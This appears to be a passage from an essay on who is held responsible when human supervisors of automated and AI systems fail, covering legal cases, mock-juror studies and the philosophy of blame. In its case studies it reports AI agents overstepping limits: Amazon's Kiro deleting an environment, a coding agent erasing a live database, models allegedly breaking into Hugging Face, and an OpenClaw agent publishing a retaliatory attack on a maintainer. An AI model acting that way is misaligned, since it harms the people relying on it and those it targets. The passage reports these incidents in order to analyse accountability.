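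Laux and Ruschemeier therefore propose reading the two articles together. They argue that if lawmakers considered automation bias important enough to name, the "necessary" training and support in Article 26 should include measures against it, as far as the deployer controls its causes. This reading is plausible, but no court has confirmed it. A council could reply that lawmakers placed the duty on providers and would have mentioned deployers if they had meant to include them.

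A provider could also read the wording as requiring only a notice, although Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the measures must actually work, because Article 14 requires effective oversight. They want the technical standards under the Act to refer to current research on how people work with AI, and to cover biases other than automation bias. A provider that worries only about automation bias might design a system that encourages people to reject too many outputs, and those mistakes would harm the deployer and the people affected.

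A decision may legally count as automated even when its human supervisor is fully aware of the bias. In its *SCHUFA* judgment on credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice considered whether the automated score had decisively shaped the final decision, even though a person formally made it. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a decision can still count as automated under EU data protection law when both provider and deployer have met their oversight duties. By that reasoning, the law could treat a benefit decision as automated even though the council's files name the caseworker as the person who made it.

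It is difficult to prove that automation bias caused a particular error. A single wrong approval could result from bias, a lack of information or an ordinary slip, and psychologists normally need many decisions to tell these apart. The parties may also disagree about whether there was an error. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring system whose provider considers selection fair if women's success rate is at least 80% of men's. If an employer interviews three of ten women and four of ten men, the ratio is 75%, but the employer may still judge the process fair, and discrimination law does not bind a court to the provider's threshold.

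Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the warnings a supervisor received and the time stamps on their decisions. The caseworker's time stamps would show an approval every 54 seconds. An expert could read that pace as a sign of inattention, but it would also reflect the workload the council had set.

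## Who has been held responsible when supervised systems failed?

Blame has sometimes fallen on the last person in the chain and sometimes on the companies above them, and different courts can reach both results for the same accident. Many of the supervisors in well-known cases were also careless, so they shared the capacity to prevent the harm with the companies. The table lists five cases where someone near the end of the chain took at least part of the blame.

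| Case | Who held the formal duty | Who else had knowledge or control | Who bore the consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air France Flight 447 (2009) | The pilots | Airbus and Air France | The pilots' reputations at first, then both companies, convicted in 2026 |
| Uber test car in Tempe (2018) | The safety driver | Uber | The driver, who got three years' probation; Uber reportedly settled with the family |
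| Dutch childcare benefits affair | Parents, who had to prove their costs, and officials, who checked claims | The tax authority and ministers | Parents first, then the government and the tax authority |
| AI-invented legal citations (since 2023) | The lawyers who signed | AI developers and law firms | Mostly the lawyers |
| Amazon cloud outage (2025) | The engineers using an AI agent | Amazon, which built the agent and set the rules for using it | Amazon blamed "user error", with no publicly known discipline |

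### Air France Flight 447

On 1 June 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly manually, and the aircraft lost the protection that normally prevents a stall. One pilot pulled the nose up, and the wings lost lift. The plane hit the Atlantic four minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board.

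French investigators described a combination of causes, but Elish argues that American news coverage reduced it to pilot error. The two pilots' controls gave no physical feedback, so neither could feel what the other was doing. When the stall became extreme, the computer treated its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped, then started again whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose. Airbus knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but not yet on this plane.

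The pilots could have saved the aircraft. It was still above 30,000 feet more than a minute after the handover, and lowering the nose would have ended the stall. But the warnings made lowering the nose seem wrong, and the two junior pilots had little experience of flying without automation. Air France controlled the training, and Airbus controlled the sensors and the cockpit design. Since all three could have prevented the crash, blaming only the pilots was misplaced.

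A lower court acquitted Airbus and Air France in 2023 because it found some imprudence but "no indisputable link of causality" with the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). In May 2026, 17 years after the crash, the Paris Court of Appeal convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter and called them "solely and entirely responsible", as Arab News' *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter* (2026) reports. According to Airways, the court thought the companies could have prevented the accident by dealing sooner with sensor icing and inadequate training.

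Airbus and Air France each received the maximum fine of €225,000, a few minutes' revenue for either company, according to Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026). Both said they would appeal to France's highest court. The president of the victims' association said the verdict had "rehabilitated" the dead pilots. The word "solely" is hard to reconcile with the minutes in which the crew could still have recovered the plane, but the verdict shows that a long inquiry can shift blame from front-line operators back to companies.

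The Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 are a clearer example of pilots lacking knowledge they needed. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) write in *Unsafe at any AUC* that Boeing defended a new subsystem to regulators by citing its success on a military aircraft, although the MAX version differed in important ways that pilots did not know about. In 2021, Boeing agreed to pay a $243.6 million criminal penalty as part of a larger settlement. The only person to stand trial was a former Boeing technical pilot, whom a jury acquitted in 2022.

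### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was behind the wheel. Her job was to watch the road and take over if the system failed.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, found failings on both sides. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), Vasquez was streaming a television show and spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and up again about one second before it. The street was lit well enough to see Herzberg, and an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. Vasquez's lawyers disputed part of this, saying she was looking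 at a work messaging program on one phone while the show played on another, Newsday (2023) reported.

Uber's system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the system stopped using her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing the road outside marked crossings, although its test drivers had seen people do this and their training covered it.

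The system determined 1.2 seconds before impact that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to rely on the driver in such situations and to hold back emergency braking for one second, partly to avoid reacting to false alarms. Uber had also turned off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking because of possible radar interference. Volvo's simulations suggested this feature might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

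About five months earlier, Uber had reduced the crew of its test cars from two people to one. A camera filmed the driver, but supervisors told investigators that they rarely watched the recordings. Regular checks could have revealed that drivers were using their phones.

The NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors. The board stresses that it does not assign blame, and federal law bars the use of its reports as evidence in damages claims, but readers can easily mistake the ranking for a judgment of blame. Transport Topics' *NTSB Slams Uber Self-Driving Car Unit's Safety Culture* reports that the board's chairman described the actions of both the system and the driver as symptoms of an ineffective safety culture.

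Prosecutors had cleared Uber of criminal liability by the time MIT Technology Review's *When algorithms mess up, the nearest human gets the blame* (2019) appeared. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", while her lawyer argued that Uber's decision to leave her alone in the car had made a crash inevitable. Uber reportedly settled a lawsuit with Herzberg's family, according to FreightWaves' *Uber's "inadequate safety culture" contributed to fatal crash*.

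Vasquez passes most of the capacity test. She had a brake pedal, a clear view, enough time and the authority to stop. If the NTSB is right that she was watching her phone, she chose to do so. Her self-control is harder to judge, because the NTSB called her long distraction a typical effect of "automation complacency", the tendency to stop watching a system that rarely fails. Uber could have countered this with the measures it took after the crash, when it put a second person back in each car and installed cameras that alert the driver and a supervisor if the driver looks away for several seconds.

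Vasquez therefore deserved some of the blame. But accountability was misplaced because only she faced a criminal penalty, although Uber had designed both the car's response to emergencies and the job she failed to do. Prosecutors may have had legal reasons for charging only her. The acquittal of Airbus and Air France in 2023 shows how hard it can be to prove that a company's general failings caused a particular death.

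### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch childcare benefits affair is the closest real parallel to the council's fraud-scoring system, although here mainly the claimants suffered for other people's mistakes. From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to score benefit claims for the risk of error or fraud. One of the model's risk factors was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials reviewed the highest-scoring claims, but Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that they received no information about why a claim had scored highly. They could search the file for problems but could not tell whether the score was justified.

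The model helped choose whom to check, but harsh rules caused most of the harm. The authority interpreted the law to mean that parents who lacked proof for a small part of their childcare costs had to repay the whole benefit, often tens of thousands of euros. The Netherlands' highest administrative court upheld this interpretation until October 2019.

The parents had a formal duty to prove their costs, but many could not do so because the authority did not tell them which document was missing or what they had done wrong. The authority had the relevant knowledge. In 2017 one of its lawyers, Sandra Palmen, warned in a memo that it had treated a group of parents unlawfully and should compensate them, but managers did not act on her advice.

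Blame shifted to the government only after journalists and members of parliament had investigated for years. A parliamentary inquiry described the parents' treatment as an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the Dutch government resigned the following month. The prime minister, Mark Rutte, won the next election and stayed in office. In December 2021, the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data, but the money stayed within the state. Prosecutors decided not to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority.

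The officials who reviewed the scores lacked the information to do it well, but the harm fell on parents, who had even less information and no control over the system. Parents lost their savings and sometimes their homes. The burden was misplaced long before anyone asked who was to blame.

### Lawyers and invented citations

A lawyer can usually find out whether a cited case exists by looking it up. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the New York lawyer Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT to research an injury claim against an airline, and the resulting court filing cited cases that did not exist. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing without checking them. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly.

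Schwartz had a partial excuse at first. He said he had not known that ChatGPT could invent cases, and his firm's research service covered few federal decisions. But the airline's lawyers told the court that they could not find the cases, and the judge ordered copies. Schwartz went back to ChatGPT for the text, and the lawyers on his side filed what it produced. The judge wrote that using a reliable AI tool for assistance was not inherently improper. He sanctioned the lawyers who had filed the cases because they had failed to check them and had stood by them after the court raised questions.

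These lawyers were the right people to hold responsible because they had the knowledge, time and authority to prevent the harm, especially after the warning. Checking that ten cited cases exist might take an hour, and a lawyer without that time can ask for an extension or leave the citations out. OpenAI could make its model invent fewer cases, but it could not know which answers would end up in a court filing.

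Blame is harder to divide within a firm. In *Wadsworth v. Walmart* (2025), a lawyer at the large firm Morgan & Morgan submitted a court filing that cited cases invented by the firm's own AI tool. A federal judge in Wyoming fined him $3,000 and fined two other lawyers $1,000 each for signing the filing without reading the cases. The judge did not fine Morgan & Morgan, which had supplied the tool.

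The High Court in London paid more attention to managers in *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025). It referred lawyers to their regulators over false citations, but it also said that guidance alone was not enough to prevent misuse and called on the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical measures. Junior lawyers need those measures because they do not choose the firm's tools or set its deadlines. A junior lawyer who had to check 40 AI-written filings a day would be in much the same position as the council's caseworker.

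### "User error" at Amazon

In December 2025, Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), had an outage after engineers let an AI agent change one of its systems. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that the agent was Kiro, Amazon's own coding tool, and that it caused a 13-hour interruption when it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". GeekWire reported this account alongside Amazon's reply.

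Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, not AI. It said the event affected only a tool for tracking cloud costs, in one of its 39 regions, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. Both accounts can be true, since an engineer may have given Kiro too much access and Kiro may then have taken a destructive action. Amazon and the newspaper's sources disagree mainly about which of these to call the cause.

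Amazon built the tool, used it and employed the engineers, so it was both provider and deployer. Attributing the outage to user error moved attention away from a product Amazon sells to other companies and towards its own staff. This closely matches Elish's description of a crumple zone that protects the technology's reputation.

The engineers may well have been able to prevent the outage by restricting Kiro's access or checking its plan. But Amazon could have required a second person to approve such access, and it made peer review mandatory afterwards. The Financial Times' *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* (2026) reports that Amazon also wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week and tracked how many did. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that the outages were "entirely foreseeable". We cannot say how much blame the engineers deserve without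 knowing who set the permissions and whether the engineers understood them.

A similar dispute followed outages in Amazon's online shop in March 2026. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) reports that a briefing note for an internal meeting mentioned AI-assisted changes and new uses of AI that lacked established safeguards. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, cites a CNBC report that the reference to AI was removed before the meeting.

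Amazon said that only one of these incidents involved an AI tool. An engineer had followed the tool's wrong advice, which came from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon again called this user error, but added that its own systems had let the error spread further than it should have. It also denied introducing new approval rules for engineers who work with AI. The engineer could perhaps have checked the advice, but Amazon was responsible for the wiki, the tool and the limits on how far a mistake could spread.

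Nolan also describes a case in which self-blame was more reasonable. The engineer Alexey Grigorev used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to update a website. Because of a setup mistake on his new laptop, the agent treated the live site as safe to delete and erased a database with years of course data. He recovered the data with help from AWS. Grigorev wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" by letting it carry out changes from start to finish. Nobody else had set his workload or chosen his tools, and he could have required the agent to ask for permission. Anthropic still bears some responsibility, because it could have made the agent more careful before an irreversible step.

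### When blame reached the company

The best-known example of a company failing to shift blame onto its AI is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims case in British Columbia. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot told him he could apply within 90 days of buying the ticket. But according to another page on the website, passengers could not apply after travelling, and Air Canada refused him a refund.

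Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal understood this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, called it a remarkable submission and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. Nobody had asked an employee to check the chatbot's answers, so the airline had no supervisor to blame. The tribunal also saw no reason why Moffatt should have to check one part of the website against another, so the airline could not blame him for not reading the other page. The result fits the capacity test well, because Air Canada controlled both parts of the website.

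*Mobley v. Workday* concerns whether a software vendor can be liable for decisions that its customers formally make. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software and was rejected every time. According to his complaint, one rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let his claim that Workday had acted as the employers' agent proceed. She reasoned that the software was allegedly doing work that employers had traditionally done themselves, and that discrimination law would be much weaker if it distinguished between software and human decision-makers.

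In May 2025 she let the age discrimination claim go ahead as a nationwide collective action. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated. If the claim succeeds, the company best placed to find a pattern of discrimination across many employers could be held liable. A recruiter at one employer sees far fewer decisions and, like the participants in the hiring experiment by Wilson and colleagues, might never notice any bias.

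In *Benavides v. Tesla* (2025), the jury divided the blame between the driver and Tesla by percentage. In 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Florida with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, switched on. He dropped his phone, and as he reached for it, the car drove through an intersection at the end of the road and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Tesla argued that McGee alone was at fault, partly because his foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the automatic speed control.

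The jury held the driver, McGee, 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $42.6 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. Tesla therefore owed about $243 million, although the jury found the driver twice as responsible. McGee had settled separately with the claimants. In February 2026, the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, and Tesla had said it would appeal.

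This division is close to what the capacity test suggests. McGee could have kept his eyes on the road. Tesla could have done more to check that drivers were paying attention, as the NTSB had recommended to manufacturers in 2017 after a fatal crash involving Autopilot the year before. A civil jury can assign each party a percentage of the fault, whereas the court in the Tempe criminal case could only convict or acquit the one person prosecutors had charged. In California, prosecutors likewise charged the driver after a Tesla on Autopilot ran a red light in 2019 and killed two people, according to Newsday. Several countries have considered changing who is liable in such crashes.

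The 2026 suits against OpenAI target a company that trains the underlying models. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), California accused OpenAI on 16 November of endangering the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and of misleading the public about safety. The case followed several alleged cyberattacks involving OpenAI's models, including the July break-in at Hugging Face. Eight other states had sued in October over alleged harm to ChatGPT users, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026).

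No court had tested these allegations by early December. OpenAI was still testing the models that broke into Hugging Face, so no customer or supervisor stood between the company and the harm. The claims about ChatGPT are more complicated because users' own choices may have contributed to the harm, though OpenAI knew far more than they did about how the model behaved.

### What famous cases leave out

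These cases don't show how often accountability is misplaced. Investigators study highly publicised failures most closely, and a council that quietly dismisses a caseworker is unlikely to publish the details. Settlements keep other cases from reaching a jury. Uber reportedly settled with Herzberg's family, so no civil jury divided the blame between Uber and Vasquez the way the Florida jury did between Tesla and McGee.

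Court cases are also an unrepresentative sample. People are more likely to sue a company that can pay, which may make corporate liability look more common than it is. Lawyers who file invented citations appear in public rulings because an opponent or judge looked up the cases. Nobody knows how many false citations went unnoticed, or how many lawyers caught them before filing, so the number of sanctioned lawyers doesn't measure how often the tools fail or how often supervision works.

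### How jurors and the public divide blame

Experiments avoid some of these problems because researchers can change one fact and keep the rest of the story the same. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues had participants read about crashes in cars that a human and a machine controlled together. When only one made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When both made mistakes, participants blamed the human more than the machine. The Tempe crash was of the second kind, since both Vasquez and Uber's system failed to respond to Herzberg.

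For *Public vs physician views of liability for artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Dhruv Khullar and colleagues asked physicians and members of the American public who should be liable when care involving AI leads to an error. Respondents could choose more than one party.

| Party that should be liable | Public | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| The physician | 66.0% | 57.3% |
| The AI vendor | 32.9% | 43.8% |
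| The healthcare organisation | 22.6% | 29.2% |

Members of the public held the physician liable twice as often as the vendor. Physicians also chose their own profession most often, but they were more willing than the public to hold the other parties liable. They may have been protecting themselves, or they may know better how little control a doctor has over a hospital's software.

A doctor's legal risk also depends on what the AI recommended. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Kevin Tobia and colleagues gave about 2,000 American adults one of four stories in which a doctor accepted or rejected an AI system's advice and the patient came to harm. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged a doctor who followed the advice more favourably than one who rejected it. When the AI recommended unusual care, rejecting it gave the doctor no similar protection.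 The legally safest choice for a doctor may therefore be to agree with the AI when it recommends standard treatment, even if the patient needs something else.

In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked 1,334 American adults to act as jurors in a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. Each group read a different account of what an AI system had found on the same scan. The figures show how many sided with the patient.

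| What the mock jurors read about the AI | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist did not use AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed the problem too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI missed it too, and is wrong in 1% of the scans it clears | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI found the problem | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found it, but half of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

A radiologist who missed something that the AI had found fared much worse than one who worked without AI. If the AI had missed it too, the radiologist fared only slightly better than one who worked without AI. Buying an AI system can therefore increase a radiologist's risk of being held responsible, even if the radiologist had no say in the purchase. The hospital would benefit from the extra detections, while its staff would face a new kind of evidence against them.

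These mock jurors read a short description and decided alone, whereas real jurors hear witnesses and deliberate. The mock jurors also had to choose between the patient and the radiologist, so the percentages show how often the radiologist would lose, not how people would divide the blame among the radiologist, the hospital and the vendor.

In the brain bleed case, the share of people who sided with the patient fell from 72.9% to 48.8% once they knew that half of the AI's alarms were false. In the lung cancer case, it fell only from 78.7% to 73.1%. A supervisor's defence may therefore depend on an error rate that the provider holds. A tribunal that heard that the council's system was 97% accurate, but not that most of its flags were wrong, would probably judge the caseworker more harshly for rejecting a flag that turned out to be correct.

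## Is it ever fair to hold the last person responsible?

In the survey by Khullar and colleagues, the public held the physician liable twice as often as the AI vendor. A survey cannot show whether such judgments are fair, but sometimes they are. Supervisors can deserve blame for a harm they had a real chance to prevent, or for an earlier choice that took away that chance. Even a blameless supervisor may owe the victim an explanation, but that is no reason to make the supervisor pay compensation.

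### The argument from control and knowledge

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), philosophers usually hold that people deserve blame for an action only if they had enough control over it and were sufficiently aware of what they were doing. The case against blaming supervisors applies these two conditions:

1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if they had enough control over it and enough knowledge.
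2. The supervisor lacked the control or the knowledge.
3. Therefore the supervisor does not deserve blame, and blaming them is unfair.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so critics must either deny that blame requires both conditions or show that a particular supervisor met them.

The principle that "ought implies can" supports the same conclusion. If people have a duty to do something only when they can do it, a caseworker who cannot properly check 400 flags in six hours has no duty to do so and is not at fault for failing.

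In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applies similar reasoning to autonomous weapons. He asks who would be responsible if such a weapon did something we would normally call a war crime, and considers its designers and the officer who ordered its use, among others. In a passage that IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* reproduces, he argues that we can insist on blaming the officer only if we accept that officers will sometimes be "held entirely responsible for actions over which they had no control". He concludes that using these weapons is unfair either to the potential casualties or to the officer.

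The council's caseworker has a stronger complaint than Sparrow's officer. The officer at least gives the order to use the weapon, but the council's managers, not the caseworker, decided to use the fraud-scoring system.

### How much did the supervisor know?

In the encyclopedia's main example, John presses a button on a gym wall. It starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks her arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, he seems to have an excuse. To deserve blame, he may need to have been aware of what he was doing, its moral significance, its possible consequences, and the fact that he had an alternative.

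A caseworker who approves an unread flag on an honest claim does not know that this claimant is honest. But philosophers disagree about how specific a person's knowledge must be for them to deserve blame. Some think John is to blame for Mary's broken arm only if he foresaw that she might break it, while others think it is enough if he realised that someone might get hurt. On the second view, a caseworker who approves 370 unread flags a day may know enough, because some of those flags are almost certainly wrong. The philosopher Alexander Guerrero argues that someone who is unsure whether an act is permissible can deserve blame for going ahead, since we should hold back when we might harm others.

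Ignorance is therefore a weak defence for a caseworker who knows that the system makes mistakes. A better defence is that they had no alternative.

### Was there an alternative?

The caseworker has time to review only 30 of the day's 400 flags. They could have read any one wrongly treated claimant's file, but usually only by leaving someone else's unread. A manager who says "you could have caught this one" is right about that case, but the caseworker could not have reviewed every file. The caseworker does choose which 30 to read, and could deserve blame for choosing carelessly or with prejudice.

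The caseworker may have a real alternative to approving unread flags. If the software allows it, they could leave those flags undecided so that nobody loses a payment without a review, though a manager might forbid this. Rejecting every unread flag would let real fraud through. Resigning would not protect claimants if a successor approved the same flags.

### When an earlier choice removes the excuse

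A supervisor who lacked knowledge or control when the error happened may have had it earlier. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* uses the term derivative responsibility for cases where we "trace" responsibility back to that earlier time. John, for example, may have thrown away the gym's staff booklet without reading it. The philosopher Holly Smith calls such a choice a "benighting act", one that leaves a person ignorant of the wrong they later do. Similarly, the caseworker might have skipped the training session that explained why newly married claimants' surnames often don't match their tax records.

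However, we can presumably trace John's blame to throwing away the booklet only if he knew that this was wrong. If he thought it was advertising, we have to look for an even earlier choice that explains that mistake. Michael Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen argue that the search can end only at something the person did while believing it was wrong. People rarely do that, so on this view most people who do wrong in ignorance are blameless.

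Most philosophers think this conclusion must be mistaken, and the encyclopedia sets out several replies:

- A belief in the back of someone's mind can be enough. The caseworker need not have been thinking "this is wrong" while skipping the training.
- Laziness, arrogance or a lack of curiosity can make ignorance blameworthy, even if the person sees nothing wrong with their own attitude.
- People can deserve blame for what they should have known and could have known.

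In *A capacitarian account of culpable ignorance*, Rudy defends a version of the last reply. He thinks Zimmerman's kind of argument takes too narrow a view of control. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rudy holds people directly to blame for their ignorance if they could have become aware of the relevant facts and nothing significant prevented it.

George Sher illustrates such blame with the case of Alessandra, who leaves her dog in a hot car while she collects her children from school. A dispute at the school keeps her there for hours, and she forgets the dog, which collapses from the heat. She meant no harm and could not have predicted the delay, but many people would still blame her. The example assumes that the dispute did not distract her enough to excuse her. A quota of one flag every 54 seconds may well be distracting enough, so an overloaded supervisor can have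 an excuse even under this fairly strict theory.

Some philosophers object that people do not directly control what they notice or remember. Neil Levy argues that if noticing is partly a matter of chance, we cannot reasonably expect it of anyone in the sense that blame requires. Automation bias, for example, can make a conscientious person overlook a mistake. A caseworker who had time to open the file and did not bother is easier to blame than one who opened it and missed the outdated tax record, because a person can simply decide to open a file.

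### Reasons to hold the last person responsible

Supervisors may be the last people able to stop a harm. Once the vendor has delivered the score, only the caseworker can keep a mistaken flag from stopping a payment. This is a good reason to give the caseworker a duty to check, as long as checking is possible. But the last person involved isn't necessarily the one best able to prevent errors. The vendor could have prevented thousands of them by changing the threshold months earlier.

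Professionals also accept their roles. Surgeons choose their profession, train for it and can refuse to operate if conditions are unsafe, so it is fair to expect more of them than of bystanders. Some philosophers have proposed that a military commander could accept blame in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. This would partly answer Sparrow's complaint if the commander were free to refuse, but it would not give the commander more control over the weapon.

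A worker's acceptance of responsibility counts for less when the employer changes the job. A caseworker who joined the council to investigate claims did not agree to answer for 400 automated flags a day, and may be unable to refuse without losing the job. Faas and colleagues recommend that organisations communicate responsibilities clearly, so that supervisors understand the limits of their own and do not become scapegoats. A job description that makes the caseworker "responsible for all decisions" does not set those limits or protect the caseworker from being scapegoated.

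Holding supervisors accountable may also make them more careful about checks they can carry out, as the experiments with students suggested. Naming a supervisor also gives the victim someone to question. This can be valuable even when the supervisor did nothing wrong, because a person can answer for a harm without deserving blame for it.

### Answering without being to blame

In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener develops this difference from Bernard Williams's story of a lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck. The driver was careful, so he does not deserve blame, but it would be callous of him to say that the death had nothing to do with him. Kiener argues that the parents have a right to ask him what happened and what precautions he took, and that he must answer them. The driver can answer just by saying that he did his best and failed for reasons beyond his control.

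Kiener calls this "strict moral answerability" because it does not depend on fault. In his account, people are answerable for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind, even if they met that obligation in full. He bases this on the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that a reason still applies after someone fails to act on it. Parents who cannot take their children to the beach as planned should take them another day, or at least apologise. Likewise, the lorry driver cannot undo the accident, so the next best thing is to answer for it.

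The caseworker seems to meet Kiener's conditions, because approving the flag helped stop the payment and the job included preventing wrong approvals. The claimant can therefore ask the caseworker for an explanation. If the caseworker replies that the screen showed only a score and the council allowed 54 seconds, the claimant learns whom to question next.

Other philosophers tie answerability more closely to a person's judgment. David Shoemaker argues that the lorry driver is not answerable, because he has no bad decision to reconsider, and that answering for a harm requires an opportunity to respond to the reasons against it. Baum and colleagues, who include Kiener, reply that an earlier chance to take precautions is enough of an opportunity. This reply fits an organisation that designs its own oversight better than it fits a supervisor whose employer allowed no meaningful precautions. Such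 a supervisor would be closer to a witness, who can report what happened but has no conduct of their own to defend.

Baum and colleagues distinguish two replies that can keep an answerable person from being blamed. A justification shows that the conduct was not wrong, as when a caseworker sensibly stopped a payment because the claimant's bank had reported identity theft. An excuse admits that something went wrong but shows that blaming the person would be unfair, as when nobody had told the caseworker about surname changes. An organisation that disciplines whoever signed without considering either reply assumes that anyone who must answer for a decision is to blame for it.

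In Kiener's view, several people can each be fully answerable for the same harm, because one person's responsibility does not shrink when others share it. The engineers who build a self-driving car, the people who test it and the owner who fits unsuitable tyres may all owe the victim an answer. The caseworker's part in an error therefore does not reduce what the vendor and the council must answer for.

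Deciding whom to question first is difficult. Kiener suggests it may be appropriate to start with those who bear more responsibility, and Baum and colleagues call the order of questioning a tractable governance problem. But accountability often becomes misplaced at this point, because a claimant who can in theory question a dozen people will probably start with the person whose name is on the letter, and may never get any further.

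### Paying without being at fault

Liability determines who must pay compensation or face a legal penalty, and lawmakers can impose it without finding anyone morally to blame. Waltermann (2021) argues in *On the legal responsibility of artificially intelligent agents* that legal responsibility is a social construct and need not match any particular philosophical view of who is "really" responsible.

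She also describes what can happen when liability depends on fault. In her summary of German contract law, a company whose software agent breaks a contract may owe nothing if it can show that it did not itself violate an obligation. The other party then bears the loss, although it did nothing wrong either.

When nobody is at fault, someone still has to bear the cost, and it can be fair to choose the company. It profits from the system, can buy insurance and can include the cost in its prices. The company can pay without being to blame, so the control and knowledge argument, which is about blame, does not show that making it pay is unfair.

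These reasons do not apply to an employee. The caseworker earns the same wage however much the system saves, and cannot raise prices to cover a loss. In the earlier calculation, the caseworker missed 18.8 wrong flags a day, or about 4,100 in a working year of 220 days. If each cost €200 to correct, the total would be about €827,000, roughly 21 times what the council pays in that year for the caseworker's six hours a day at €30 an hour. The council could plan for that expense when it decides whether to buy the system.

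Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, nevertheless proposes strict liability for some people at the end of the chain. He considers workers whom AI agents hire online for physical tasks that could turn out to be parts of a crime. Under current law, he writes, their liability probably depends on what they knew. He would make them, and the agents' users, strictly liable where the risks are common knowledge.

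That limit makes the proposal less harsh, since a worker could reasonably be expected to know about such risks. But a criminal conviction normally expresses blame, and a worker cannot insure against a prison sentence. If the worker should have known the risk, prosecutors could be required to prove it. If not, a conviction would be unfair for the reasons Sparrow gives.

### Can an arrangement make accountability impossible?

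Nguyen and colleagues argue that some arrangements make accountability impossible "regardless of effort". If they are right, continuing to look for someone to blame within those arrangements would be pointless as well as unfair.

Each of the 20 questions in their checklist is meant to detect one condition. They selected the 15 papers it draws on from a search that returned 472 results, and the 27 interviews came from an earlier project. "Nominal responsibility", the condition closest to the caseworker's problem, means that someone is responsible on paper but lacks the authority to intervene. Only six of the 563 passages the researchers classified concern it, three from the papers and three from the interviews, so the study gives the problem a useful name but provides little evidence of how common it is.

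Nguyen and colleagues did not detect three of the conditions in OpenClaw, the software for running AI agents: automation bias, commercial pressure, and claims that the system was too complex to govern. The score of 17 is hard to interpret as a measure of how bad the arrangement is, partly because one question is whether the AI system has the characteristics of a natural person, and the answer would be no for any current AI system. Nguyen and colleagues also acknowledge that they chose an unusually autonomous system, which may have raised the score.

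Nguyen and colleagues' main example is an incident from early 2026. An OpenClaw agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted a change to matplotlib, a widely used programming library for drawing graphs, and Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it. The agent then published a post accusing him of discrimination and hypocrisy, and later apologised, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue OpenClaw AI wrote and published 'hit piece' on a Python developer*. At first nobody knew who was running the agent. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that observers had no basis for attributing the attack to anyone but the agent.

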